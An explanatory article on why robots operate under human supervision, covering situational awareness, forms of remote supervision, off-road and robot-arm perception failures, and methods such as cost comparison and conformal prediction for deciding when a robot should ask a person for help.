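# Why robots operate under human supervision: the limits of their situational awareness

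## What does it mean for a robot to be aware of its situation, and for a person to supervise it?

Human supervision of robots means that a person, usually at a distance, can drive, direct, advise or watch a machine that does some of its work by itself. Robotaxis, delivery robots, mining trucks and uncrewed military vehicles are mostly supervised this way. The person is generally called an *operator*, though the job title may be pilot, controller or remote assistant. A common explanation for this supervision is that robots have limited *situational awareness*. Situational awareness means perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean for the task, and predicting what will happen next.

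On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus had stopped on the far side of an undivided road to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers who approach such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the robotaxi passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released them in March.

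### Three levels of awareness

The idea of situational awareness comes from research on people. IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, an overview of the subject, traces its study mainly to investigations of aviation accidents and credits the formal definition to the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) set out a model of how people make decisions as conditions change. Her definition has three levels: perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehension of what those elements mean, and projection of their status in the near future.

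A pilot who reads the altimeter perceives her altitude. She comprehends it if she realises that the aircraft is too low for the terrain, and she projects if she foresees that the aircraft will reach a ridge within a minute. She can read the instrument correctly and still fail at either of the later steps.

The phrase about a volume of time and space also limits the awareness required to what bears on the task while the task lasts. A floor-cleaning machine in an empty shop at night needs far less information than a car on a city street, so the same sensors and software might be adequate for the machine but fall well short for the car. A robot's awareness is therefore best judged by whether it is good enough for a given job in a given place.

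Robotics came to the concept late. Bavle, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *From SLAM to Situational Awareness*, observed that roboticists had studied sensing, mapping and image processing in separate compartments, and proposed Endsley's definition as a way of joining them. (SLAM, simultaneous localization and mapping, is the technique by which a robot builds a map of an unfamiliar place while estimating its own position in it.)

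In their scheme, perception covers outward-facing sensors, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and inward-facing sensors that report the robot's own speed or temperature. It also covers the algorithms that turn raw readings into usable measurements. Lidar gives distance with little processing, while getting depth from a camera image takes a good deal. Each sensor has its own blind spots, so designers combine several. Radar, for example, can detect transparent surfaces that lidar tends to miss.

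A robot's comprehension can be direct or accumulated. Direct comprehension interprets current sensor readings, such as by labeling a shape as a pedestrian or a bicycle. Accumulated comprehension is a model, such as a map, that the robot builds over time. What the robot can do with the model depends on what it records. A robot whose map marks only occupied space can avoid a closed door, but it can plan a route through the door if the map also records what a door is for.

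Projection forecasts the future states of the robot and of the people and vehicles near it. It was the weakest of the three layers when the journal version of *From SLAM to Situational Awareness* appeared in 2023. The survey described forecasting as in its infancy and found that it gave meaningful results only with perfect data from the other two layers. An error in perception therefore tends to cause errors in the layers that depend on it.

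The prompt in Austin seems to have concerned comprehension. The car's system had detected enough to stop, but it was still unclear whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active. Projection depended largely on the answer, since active signals mean that children may be about to cross.

A robot's "awareness" here means the information it has extracted from its surroundings and what it can do with that information. The word does not imply that the robot has experiences. Military writers use it in the same way. *Current and Future Challenges in Augmenting Situational Awareness for Remote Autonomous Systems*, a paper by Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues for the Australian Army, treats situational awareness as a property of the machine and uses a surveillance drone as an example. The drone's cameras and sensors collect raw data, such as the number and positions of enemy troops.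 Software turns these data into attributes, such as the force's density and pattern of movement, and then infers a situation from the attributes, such as a likely attack.

### The robot's awareness and the operator's

The operator also has situational awareness, both of the robot and of its surroundings, and gets most of it through the robot's sensors. Jagarlamudi and colleagues describe a battle in which a drone compiles an overview and sends it to a remote headquarters, where a commander concludes from it that the troops should fall back. The drone's software holds one picture of the battlefield and the commander forms another, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

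People and robots also go wrong for different reasons. Endsley named attention and working memory as the critical limits on people, who miss what they are not looking at and forget what they saw a minute ago. A robot's detector has no lapses of attention, but it fails when a sensor returns nothing useful or when an object resembles nothing in its training data. The remedies therefore differ, since a better sensor in Austin might have made the question unnecessary but would not have corrected the agent's answer.

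Making a robot more autonomous can make it harder to supervise. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists loss of situational awareness among the problems that automation causes for operators, along with overreliance and the decay of manual skill. A person who no longer steers the robot has less reason to keep track of where it is.

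### Forms of supervision

Forms of supervision differ in how much of each action depends on the person. The table lists them from most to least human involvement.

| Form | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers the robot's movements continuously over a link | The robot has no instructions and must stop |
| Supervisory control | Sets goals, follows progress and intervenes | The robot carries on with the steps it has |
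| Remote assistance | Gives information or advice when the robot sends a request | The robot waits, finds another way or ends the trip |
| Monitoring with a veto | Watches the robot's intended actions and can block them | The action goes ahead |
| Review afterwards | Examines what the robot did | The action has already happened |

Scales of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on machines that work under water at a person's command. Underwater jobs varied too much for a fixed program, and no computer of the time could do them unaided, so the problem was how to divide the work between person and computer. Chen and colleagues print a later version with ten levels. At level 1, the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 5, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves. At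 level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 10, the computer acts and ignores the person.

Taking a nut off a bolt with an underwater arm shows how supervisory control differs from teleoperation. Under teleoperation, the operator moves the arm herself through every turn. Under supervisory control, she writes a short routine that makes the arm grip the nut, turn it half a revolution and pull. If the pull meets resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm goes back and turns it again. She watches the routine run, takes over if the grip slips, and writes a better routine next time. Chen and colleagues list the supervisor's roles as planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. The arm's awareness of the nut consists of a single force reading, which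 is enough for this job.

Remote assistance is a newer arrangement, and its definition comes from road vehicles. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation in its standard J3016, currently *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). That edition added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definitions. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" to a driverless vehicle by a person elsewhere, so that the trip can continue "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". ADS stands for automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the driving. In remote driving,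 the road version of teleoperation, a person elsewhere does some or all of the driving in real time, including braking and steering.

By this wording, the agent in Michigan assisted the car and did not drive it. Waymo draws the same distinction. Its *Fleet response* (2024) compared the service to phoning a friend, and its *Advice, not control* adds that agents do not continuously monitor vehicles and that the driving system can use or reject their advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman accepts that the agents are not full teleoperators, but holds that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", which would raise questions about their qualifications. Waymo has an obvious interest in the milder description, but the two sides disagree less about what the agents do than about what to call it. J3016 classifies the act by its form (advice or steering),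 while Koopman is concerned with responsibility, and a single word of advice can come just before a car passes a school bus. The industry has begun to treat the work as an occupation. In August, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published guidance on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants (AVSC, 2026).

The ten-level list has no level for remote assistance as Waymo describes it, where the person suggests and the computer decides. Level 5 reverses those roles. The table is also not ordered by how much effort supervision takes. A remote assistant can ignore a vehicle until a request arrives, but someone who holds a veto has to keep watching to know when to use it.

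A *human in the loop* is someone whose decision the system must wait for before acting, as in teleoperation or approval at level 5. A *human on the loop* watches a system that will act unless the person stops it, which is monitoring with a veto. Someone who only reviews an action afterwards is out of the loop for that action. In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Jagarlamudi and colleagues apply "human-in-the-loop" to any process in which a commander receives input from an autonomous system and sends back commands or feedback, which would cover most of the table. The table's third column is therefore a safer guide than the label. Remote assistance puts a person in the loop only while a request is open, and perhaps not fully even then if the system may reject the answer.

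### Where a robot may work, and how it stops

A robot's awareness is good enough only for some tasks and places, so engineers specify which ones. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system "is specifically designed to function", in the J3016 wording that Brettin and colleagues quote. The conditions include geography, weather, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. A robotaxi's domain might include the streets of one city but exclude roadworks.

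When a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it is meant to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition barely specifies how good the stop must be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for a minimum standard, as he has for four years. He is concerned about vehicles that wait for remote assistance in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop. He says these vehicles arguably belong at J3016's Level 3, where a person must be ready to step in, rather than Level 4, where the system handles all the driving within its domain and needs nobody to take over.

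Brettin and colleagues describe a case that involves both definitions. An automated car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to handle, and a remote operator guides it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the car. The car might hit a worker, or it might brake as hard as it can and be hit from behind. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, using a dedicated system. If they are right, a remote operator cannot replace all of a robot's own awareness, because the robot needs enough to stop safely when the operator loses control.

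Within that limit, the explanation from awareness is that people supervise robots to fill gaps in the robots' awareness. A teleoperator supplies most of the comprehension and projection that a machine lacks, while a remote assistant may supply a single missing classification. As robots come to perceive, understand and predict well enough for their tasks, people should move down the table and eventually stop supervising. This explanation would be in doubt if supervision stayed the same after the gaps had closed, or if the supervisor knew less about the scene than the robot did.

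## What do today's robots fail to see, understand and predict?

Limited situational awareness can explain why robots are supervised only if they miss things that matter for their work. Off-road driving is a good place to look for such gaps, because open country has no lanes or kerbs to simplify the task and engineers have described failures at almost every stage between the sensors and the steering.

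Much of this work comes from RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began in 2021 and was nearly finished in January, according to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026). DARPA wanted software that could drive any suitably equipped ground vehicle across country at useful speeds, without GPS or a route mapped in advance. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) led one of the teams.

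The test vehicles carry several lidars, stereo and infrared cameras, and radar, according to Army Technology. *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2024) describes how JPL's software turns such readings into a decision. The software first lays the lidar points over the camera images, giving each point a position and a visual description. It collects the points in a three-dimensional grid, then flattens the grid into a map with layers for elevation, obstacles and planning costs. Finally, the planner simulates many possible paths over the map and uses their costs to work out a good one. Each stage works mainly from the previous stage's output, so it can rarely recover information lost earlier.

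### From the sensors to the steering

Sensors can't detect what is hidden behind something else. A vehicle climbing a hill may have no information about the summit, a case that *RoadRunner* (2024) describes as inherently difficult. The robot's own body can also block the view. On one long run in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), people had to intervene eight times, twice because of small trees that were outside the camera's field of view and hidden from the lidar by the pillars supporting the sensors. Dust can also block sensors temporarily, as *Demonstrating HOUND* (2023) shows with a fast off-road research vehicle. Rain scatters a lidar's light, and a low sun can wash out a camera image.

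Ditches are harder still, because a ditch often appears only as missing data. The lidar's light passes over the near edge and nothing comes back from the bottom. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) reports on long drives in the same vehicle JPL used for its RACER work. Hitting ditches too fast was the main cause of serious damage to the vehicle. It also stopped and reversed at a creek, because reflections from the water had produced a deep ditch in the elevation map where there was none.

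Missing a ditch is far worse than detecting one that isn't there, but repeated false detections can slow a vehicle considerably. According to *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023), vehicles can usually cross a ditch safely at about 1 to 3 metres per second, while their normal speed in those tests was 7 to 10 metres per second. Each false detection therefore makes the vehicle slow to less than half its normal speed unnecessarily.

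Plants cause a similar confusion. If the lidar detects only the top of a bush, the map shows a ridge. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), tall grass and overhanging branches appeared as solid in the height map, creating "phantom" walls that narrowed or closed the path. The robot's data also left out exposed roots, loose stones and thin tree trunks, which frequently caused impacts or losses of grip from which the robot could not recover.

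Combining sensors (*fusion*) reduces such errors, but designers must decide what to use each sensor for. The stereo cameras on the JPL vehicle gave denser and faster readings than the lidar, but their depth estimates could cause problems with obstacles, so the software used the cameras only for labels such as "trail". If the cameras identified the ground ahead as a trail, the software no longer treated it as unknown, even where the lidar had returned too few points. This allowed the vehicle to drive close to its maximum speed on trails, but its safety then depended on the label being correct. On one steep climb, the software wrongly detected a trail to the left. The error cleared almost immediately at the crest, but the wheels had already turned left under high throttle, and the vehicle slid. The slide did no harm because the vehicle was on open ground.

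*Localisation*, the robot's estimate of its own position, can fail while everything else works. Gibson and colleagues degraded the GPS signal in their tests, which made the vehicle slow down and swerve near the points it had to reach. Maps made in advance also help less in open country than in a city. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, said in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* that even the highest-resolution maps lacked the detail his vehicles needed. In combat, the terrain might have changed since someone mapped it.

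JPL's onboard software takes half a second to turn a sensor reading into a finished map, according to *RoadRunner M&M* (2024). A vehicle at 30 miles per hour covers nearly 7 metres in that time. The same software filled gaps in the map by simple interpolation from nearby cells. *RoadRunner* instead used a neural network that drew more on the camera images, and it roughly halved the mean squared error, from 0.0216 to 0.0113. Most of the gain came at longer distances. The researchers did not expect any improvement close to the vehicle, because the old map was already nearly identical there to the reference they measured against.

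The next stage attaches labels, and software can only use the labels on its list. Young said his teams encountered barbed-wire fences in the field but had no category for them. Gibson and colleagues sorted terrain into trails, obstacles that the vehicle could cross slowly, such as bushes, and obstacles that it could never cross, such as trees. Everything else was unknown. A fence would have to fit into one of these categories, and thin wire may not return enough lidar points to count as an obstacle.

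The planner comes last and has to allow for every earlier gap. JPL's planner treated unknown ground as a deadly obstacle. It also required the next five seconds of driving to stay on known, safe ground, which is more time than the vehicle needs to stop from full speed. At 30 miles per hour, the vehicle needs clear readings up to 67 metres ahead, where lidar points are sparse, so perception was the main limit on its speed along trails. Gibson and colleagues expect that denser lidar or a faster map would raise the average speed without changing the planner.

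A robot can often respond to a gap in awareness by slowing down instead of calling for a person, so how much supervision it needs depends partly on how quickly its owner wants the job done. *TravSUITE* (2026) tested this on an all-terrain vehicle over a 1.4-kilometre course with snow, vegetation and man-made obstacles. When the planner was set to give more weight to the worst outcomes, the vehicle drove more slowly but needed fewer interventions.

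Interventions are also an unreliable measure of poor awareness. Of the eight on the long run with the hidden trees, five happened because the tyres slipped on wet ground, even when the robot drove cautiously, and one because the planner had smoothed out a series of tight turns between trees. Only the other two were clearly failures to see. A single run proves little, but counting all eight as evidence of limited awareness would have overstated the problem fourfold.

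### What RACER measured

The programme's third experiment ended its first phase in March 2023. Teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of roughly 4 to 11 miles each and reached about 25 miles per hour, according to DARPA (2023). Joint Forces, which reprinted the announcement, reports a total of 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 miles per hour. The original goal was to keep up with an M1 Abrams tank, whose average speed Young put at about 17 miles per hour.

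The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of how the software coped with unfamiliar ground. The teams had never worked at the site, seen sensor data from it or practiced there before the official courses began. Their vehicles completed over 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles over terrain with trees, rocks, creeks and half-hidden ditches. They covered more than 150 miles with nobody on board, at up to 30 miles per hour, and did equally well at night, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

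A vehicle described by Gibson and colleagues averaged 6.2 metres per second, or about 14 miles per hour, over 3.3 kilometres of fields, woods and trail. On clear trails it averaged between 9.5 and 11 metres per second. These figures are closer to a best case than to an average, because the researchers wanted to show what the planner could do and chose examples from places where perception was working well.

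How often a person had to step in is the most important measure for supervision. DARPA set lower intervention rates as a goal for the second phase, but did not give a rate when it announced the Texas results. In its account of the programme's end, which has a section headed "No Babysitter Needed", DARPA says that vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the final tests, but it gives no intervention counts or speeds for the eighth and last experiment. Young also said that retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. That is plausible and would be useful to an army, but the claim comes from the programme's own manager.

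RACER's results also provide little evidence of how well robots deal with people. Young described getting the vehicle through its environment as the basic skill, and detecting enemy forces as a "next-level skill" that would need different sensors and algorithms. Upright obstacles such as a bombed-out vehicle were already easy, since the robot could drive around them without having to interpret them, which is the next difficulty.

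### When the label is right but the meaning is unclear

A robot can have a clear image and label it correctly but still not know what to do, because the right response depends on context. A raised hand can be a greeting or an order to stop, and a uniform can help show which. A row of cones may mean that the road is closed or that a crew forgot to remove them. A person lying on the floor may be asleep or injured, and it matters whether the floor is in a bedroom or a collapsed building. The school bus in Austin posed the same sort of problem.

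Researchers led from the University of Birmingham tried to give a robot some of this context in *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* (2025). Their software is meant for disaster sites and nuclear facilities, where a robot goes in and its supervisor stays outside. It computes four indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 1: noise in the laser readings, which can disrupt navigation; risk to the robot; signs of human activity; and gamma radiation.

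The risk indicator is the easiest to follow. The robot looks for hazard signs, gives each detected sign a severity H according to its type, and divides by the square of its distance d:

risk = H₁/d₁² + H₂/d₂² + …

Halving the distance to a sign therefore quadruples its contribution. The software then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1, so six high-risk signs count for barely more than five. The severities depend on who is at risk. An explosives sign ranks high, but a poison sign ranks low because poison does not harm a robot. The poison sign would be much more serious for a rescuer who walks in behind the robot.

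When a robot's camera cannot see any victims, the robot can score signs of human activity instead. Glasses, keys, phones and watches count most, because people tend to carry them on their bodies, while laptops and backpacks count least. The score also depends on how widely the objects are scattered. It can indicate that someone may be nearby, but it cannot distinguish an office where someone is trapped from one that everyone left in a hurry.

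The researchers combine the four indicators into a single figure, which they call *situational semantics richness*. The software gives high indicators disproportionately large weights, so that one serious hazard is not lost among several mild readings. It then smooths the result over the last five seconds. A high value means the situation is complicated and may need a human expert's attention.

The team tested the system on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in a mock disaster site with hazard signs, scattered belongings and a piece of uranium rock. In the first experiment, the team placed hazards separately and ran the robot ten times in each of three cases. The combined score followed whichever hazard was strongest at the time. In the second experiment, the team mixed two or three hazards in 12 arrangements and ran the robot five times in each. Most of the strong hazards correlated at least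 moderately with the combined score, though the correlations were weaker in some mixed scenes. Errors of perception carried over into comprehension here too. In one case, the score dipped because the robot turned towards a black curtain and lost sight of a hazard sign.

These results show that the score responds to its inputs as the designers intended, but not that it leads to better decisions. The researchers left decisions based on the score for later work, and they had no earlier system to compare theirs with. They also set the severities and weights by hand, which makes the score easy for a supervisor to understand but limits the robot's comprehension to what its designers thought of in advance.

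### Why people are hard to predict

Robots make mistakes even in the easiest predictions, those where physics settles the outcome. Gibson and colleagues' vehicle slid repeatedly in a muddy field, at one point moving sideways at about 5 metres per second. Its model of its own motion did not take the ground's appearance into account, so it did not predict the slides at all. The vehicle avoided a collision because its planner allowed a wide margin in the direction of the slide.

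Keeping a wide margin works less well around people. A pedestrian at a kerb could be almost anywhere within a few metres two seconds later, and a car that kept clear of all those places might never get down a busy street. The robot has to narrow the possibilities by working out what the pedestrian intends to do. Position and speed alone are not enough for this, because they can be the same for someone about to cross and someone waiting for a friend.

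A forecast of a person's path therefore has two parts, which a standard formula combines:

P(path) = sum over intentions of P(intention | evidence) × P(path | intention)

If a pedestrian is equally likely to wait or to cross, a robot that averages the two will predict a person standing in the middle of the lane, which matches neither intention. It is better to keep both possibilities open and look for evidence that favours one of them. That evidence is often slight, such as a glance over the shoulder or a ball rolling into the road, and the robot must perceive it and understand what it means in order to use it.

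Unlike a ditch, a person also responds to what the robot does. If a self-driving car slows down, a pedestrian may take this as an invitation to cross. The car's forecast of what the pedestrian will do therefore depends on its own plan, which in turn depends on the forecast.

DARPA compares RACER's perception software to a driver using past experience on a country road. The driver keeps going over the crest of a hill because roads seldom end there, but slows down on seeing a badly parked car and some orange cones. Such expectations are quite reliable for roads but less so for people, whose behaviour varies more and who have reasons that no sensor can detect.

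### How far have general robot models closed the gap?

Engineers cannot write down every label and expectation by hand, so many now hope that robots can learn them from large amounts of data. A *vision-language model* takes images and text and produces text. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. These models learn from much more than robotics data, so they might have some of the general knowledge that a fixed list of labels lacks.

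On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, several models succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how ten models perform when one thing about the task changes: the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting or background, the noise in the images, or the arrangement of the objects. The test has 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026). Under the official rules, a model trains only on the ordinary tasks and attempts each variant once.

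Some drops were severe. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of an open model, succeeded on 97.1% of unchanged tasks but only 59.7% after the camera moved. UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 4.3%. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT and π0 (pi-zero), both tested in 2025, with MCF-Proto, a model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% with no change) | π0 (94.2% with no change) | MCF-Proto (2026) |
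|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 69.7% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 98.3% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 82.1% |

Some of the good scores reflect less understanding than they seem to. Most of the 2025 models that coped with changes in lighting had a second camera on the arm's wrist, close to the object, where the light matters less. Three such models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time when Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, but almost never when they blacked out both. Extra objects on the table had little effect on several models, but moving the target object made them fail much more often, so they seem to have learned where it usually was.

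The language tests were more troubling. With the instruction left blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks as it had with the instruction, and got much worse only on the longest tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task anyway. An arm that picks up the soup when asked for the sauce can see and move well enough, but it has not understood how the instruction relates to the scene.

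Results have improved since. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5, a successor to π0, scored highest across all the changes, with 84.6% against 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The best models can now handle changes of lighting and background nearly every time, at least in this simulation. Models are also quickly getting better at handling changes to the arm's starting position. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% on these with a model that also learns to predict how a scene will change.

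Moving the camera or rearranging objects still causes frequent failures. The model in *ΔWAM* succeeds only 60.9% of the time when the camera is moved, about 15 points behind the best competitor, and 58.4% when the layout is changed. (The paper reports an overall score of 87.8%, but these figures allow at most about 83% when weighted by the number of variants that *DIVA* lists, even with a perfect score on image noise.) Progress can also be uneven. The new model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* lost 1.6 points when the lighting changed, but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. The papers trained their models in different ways, so small differences between their results mean little.

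The camera problem may be easier to manage than it looks, because a factory can fix a camera in place and a manufacturer can build every robot with its cameras in the same positions. But nobody can standardize the layout of strangers' kitchens, and a robot that moves around a house will see each object from many angles wherever its cameras are mounted.

A new home also changes several things at once, while most of these tests change only one. OpenVLA-OFT keeps about 61% of its original success rate when the camera moves and about 79% when the layout changes. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would lower its success rate from 97% to about 47%. The real figure could be higher, or it could be lower if one change makes the other harder to cope with. These figures are also for simulated tasks that the model had practised, with no people or pets in the room.

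## When should a robot ask a person instead of acting or stopping?

Robots misjudge many scenes, but this does not by itself explain why they call on people. A robot could also carry on and accept an occasional mistake, or stop and wait. The case for asking depends on five premises:

1. The robot will meet situations that it misjudges.
2. Some of these mistakes are costly.
3. The robot can detect enough of these situations before it acts.
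4. A person would judge them better than the robot does.
5. The link between the robot and the person works when the robot needs it.

The tests of off-road vehicles and robot arms leave little doubt that robots misjudge situations. A machine with a narrow enough job might not, and then limited awareness would be no reason to supervise it. The seriousness of mistakes varies more. A kitchen robot that picks up the soup instead of the sauce can put it back, so letting it make the mistake and having someone review its work later may take less effort than having it ask every time.

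Detection is the hardest requirement, because the robot has to recognise the limits of its awareness with the same limited sensors and software. If a vehicle's map shows flat ground where there is a ditch, nothing prompts the vehicle to ask for help. Remote assistance cannot prevent this kind of mistake, because it starts with a request. Someone would have to watch the vehicle continuously, or its owner would have to keep it away from ground with ditches.

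If operators are no more reliable than the robot, asking them only adds a delay. In the Austin school bus case, the robotaxi detected that it was unsure, stopped and asked a remote agent over a working link, but the agent's answer was wrong. One reason operators can be unreliable is that they usually see the scene only through the robot's sensors.

A robot may need help in a place where it cannot reach anyone. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for caves and tunnels, where radio only reaches nearby robots. The robots explore separately and meet in pairs at agreed times and places to exchange maps. At least one of them has to return to the operator within a set interval, bringing any requests for help. Some of the robots then form a chain from the operator to the robot that needs help, each close enough to the next for a good signal. If there are too few robots,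 the operator moves closer. Through the chain, the operator can watch live video and drive the robot, for instance to push open a door. Asking for help delays the robot, which has to wait for the messenger and the chain, and the robots in the chain cannot explore.

### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation can show which option is best. Suppose that the robot has a probability p of making a mistake if it acts, and that the mistake would cause a loss L. Asking causes a delay that costs C, and there is a probability q that the operator makes a mistake with the same loss. Stopping costs S. The expected costs are:

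- acting: pL
- asking: C + qL
- stopping: S

The robot should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If p = 0.02, L = 1,000, C = 3, q = 0.005 and S = 10, the expected loss is pL = 20 for acting, C + qL = 3 + 5 = 8 for asking, and S = 10 for stopping, so the robot should ask.

This result depends heavily on the operator's error rate and on the delay in getting an answer. If q is 0.01, the expected loss from asking is 13 and the robot should stop, even though the operator is half as likely as the robot to make a mistake. Stopping is also better if a longer delay raises C from 3 to 6, perhaps because many robots are asking at once, since the expected loss from asking is then 11.

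Asking is better than acting when (p − q)L is greater than C, that is, when the operator can be expected to prevent a loss greater than the cost of the delay. A larger possible loss therefore favours asking over acting, but a large enough one favours stopping over both. With the original figures, the robot should act if the possible loss is below 200, ask if it is between 200 and 1,400, and stop if it is higher.

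The robot also has to estimate p. If p is really 0.02 but the software puts it at 0.005, the robot calculates an expected loss of only 5 from acting, so it acts without asking. The actual expected loss is 20, which is 12 more than from asking. If the robot instead puts p at 0.02 when it is really 0.005, it asks unnecessarily, for an expected loss of 8 instead of 5. With these figures, overconfidence adds four times as much expected loss as excessive caution. It is also harder to notice, because operators are annoyed by unnecessary questions but see no sign of a missing one until something goes wrong.

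The calculation leaves out a good deal, including how the consequences of stopping depend on where the robot is and what is behind it. The probabilities p and q are also connected, since fog that makes the robot's software less accurate will probably also confuse a person watching the same video.

### Can a robot tell when it might be wrong?

A robot's confidence is useful for this calculation only if it is *calibrated*, meaning it matches how often the robot is right. If a calibrated detector reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 images, about 900 of its answers will be correct. The overconfident robot in the example reports 99.5% confidence but is right only 98% of the time.

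Engineers check calibration by grouping cases in which the robot reported similar confidence and counting the mistakes in each group. This takes many cases when mistakes are rare. In 100 cases, the overconfident robot would make about two mistakes instead of the one or none its confidence implied, and the difference could easily be bad luck. In 1,000 cases, it would make about 20 instead of five, which would be hard to dismiss as bad luck.

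Useful confidence estimates have to be well calibrated and also separate easy cases from hard ones. If half the doors in a building are locked, a robot that reports 50% confidence that each door will open is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which doors to ask about.

Calibration also holds only for inputs similar to those in the test. Many classifiers divide 100% of their confidence among a fixed list of labels, so they may confidently assign one of those labels to an object that fits none of them. The barbed-wire fences for which the RACER teams had no category are a possible example. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. One method compares the features that the network extracts from an image with those it extracts from the training images. Another trains several networks on the same task and compares their answers, which are more likely to differ on unfamiliar inputs.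 Both methods can flag a harmless car in an odd colour and miss a dangerous scene that looks ordinary, because they measure unfamiliarity rather than danger.

### KnowNo and the right number of questions

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. It is meant for robots that plan with a large language model, and it doesn't rely on calibrated confidence. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one of them is metal.

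KnowNo first has the language model write four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and adds a fifth option for anything not listed. It then asks the model which option is correct and records the model's confidence in each option's letter. Using letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend strongly on sentence length.

The next stage uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns confidence scores into a list of options with a known chance of including the right one. Suppose that the owner wants this chance to be at least 90%:

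1. People collect 400 scenarios of the kind the robot will meet and mark the correct option in each.
2. The software gives each scenario a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
3. The software sorts the scores from low to high and picks the one at position 401 × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 361st. Suppose that this score is 0.8.
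4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay on the list and the robot asks. If the instruction had mentioned the plastic bowl, the model might have given it 0.9, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

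If the new scenario is drawn in the same way as the other 400, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 401st. The correct option is on the list whenever the score is among the lowest 361, which happens with probability at least 361/401, or just over 90%. This guarantee holds however poor the model's confidence scores are, but a bad model produces longer lists, so the robot asks more often. The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration scenarios, so an owner with an unlucky set could get a lower rate. Ren and colleagues also used 400 scenarios, but adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such sets.

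Most household jobs take several steps, and each step changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo therefore scores whole sequences, using the model's lowest confidence in a correct step as the score for the sequence. It then applies the resulting threshold at every step. If the lowest-confidence step passes the threshold, all the others do too. In simulated and real tasks, KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods that Ren and colleagues compared it with.

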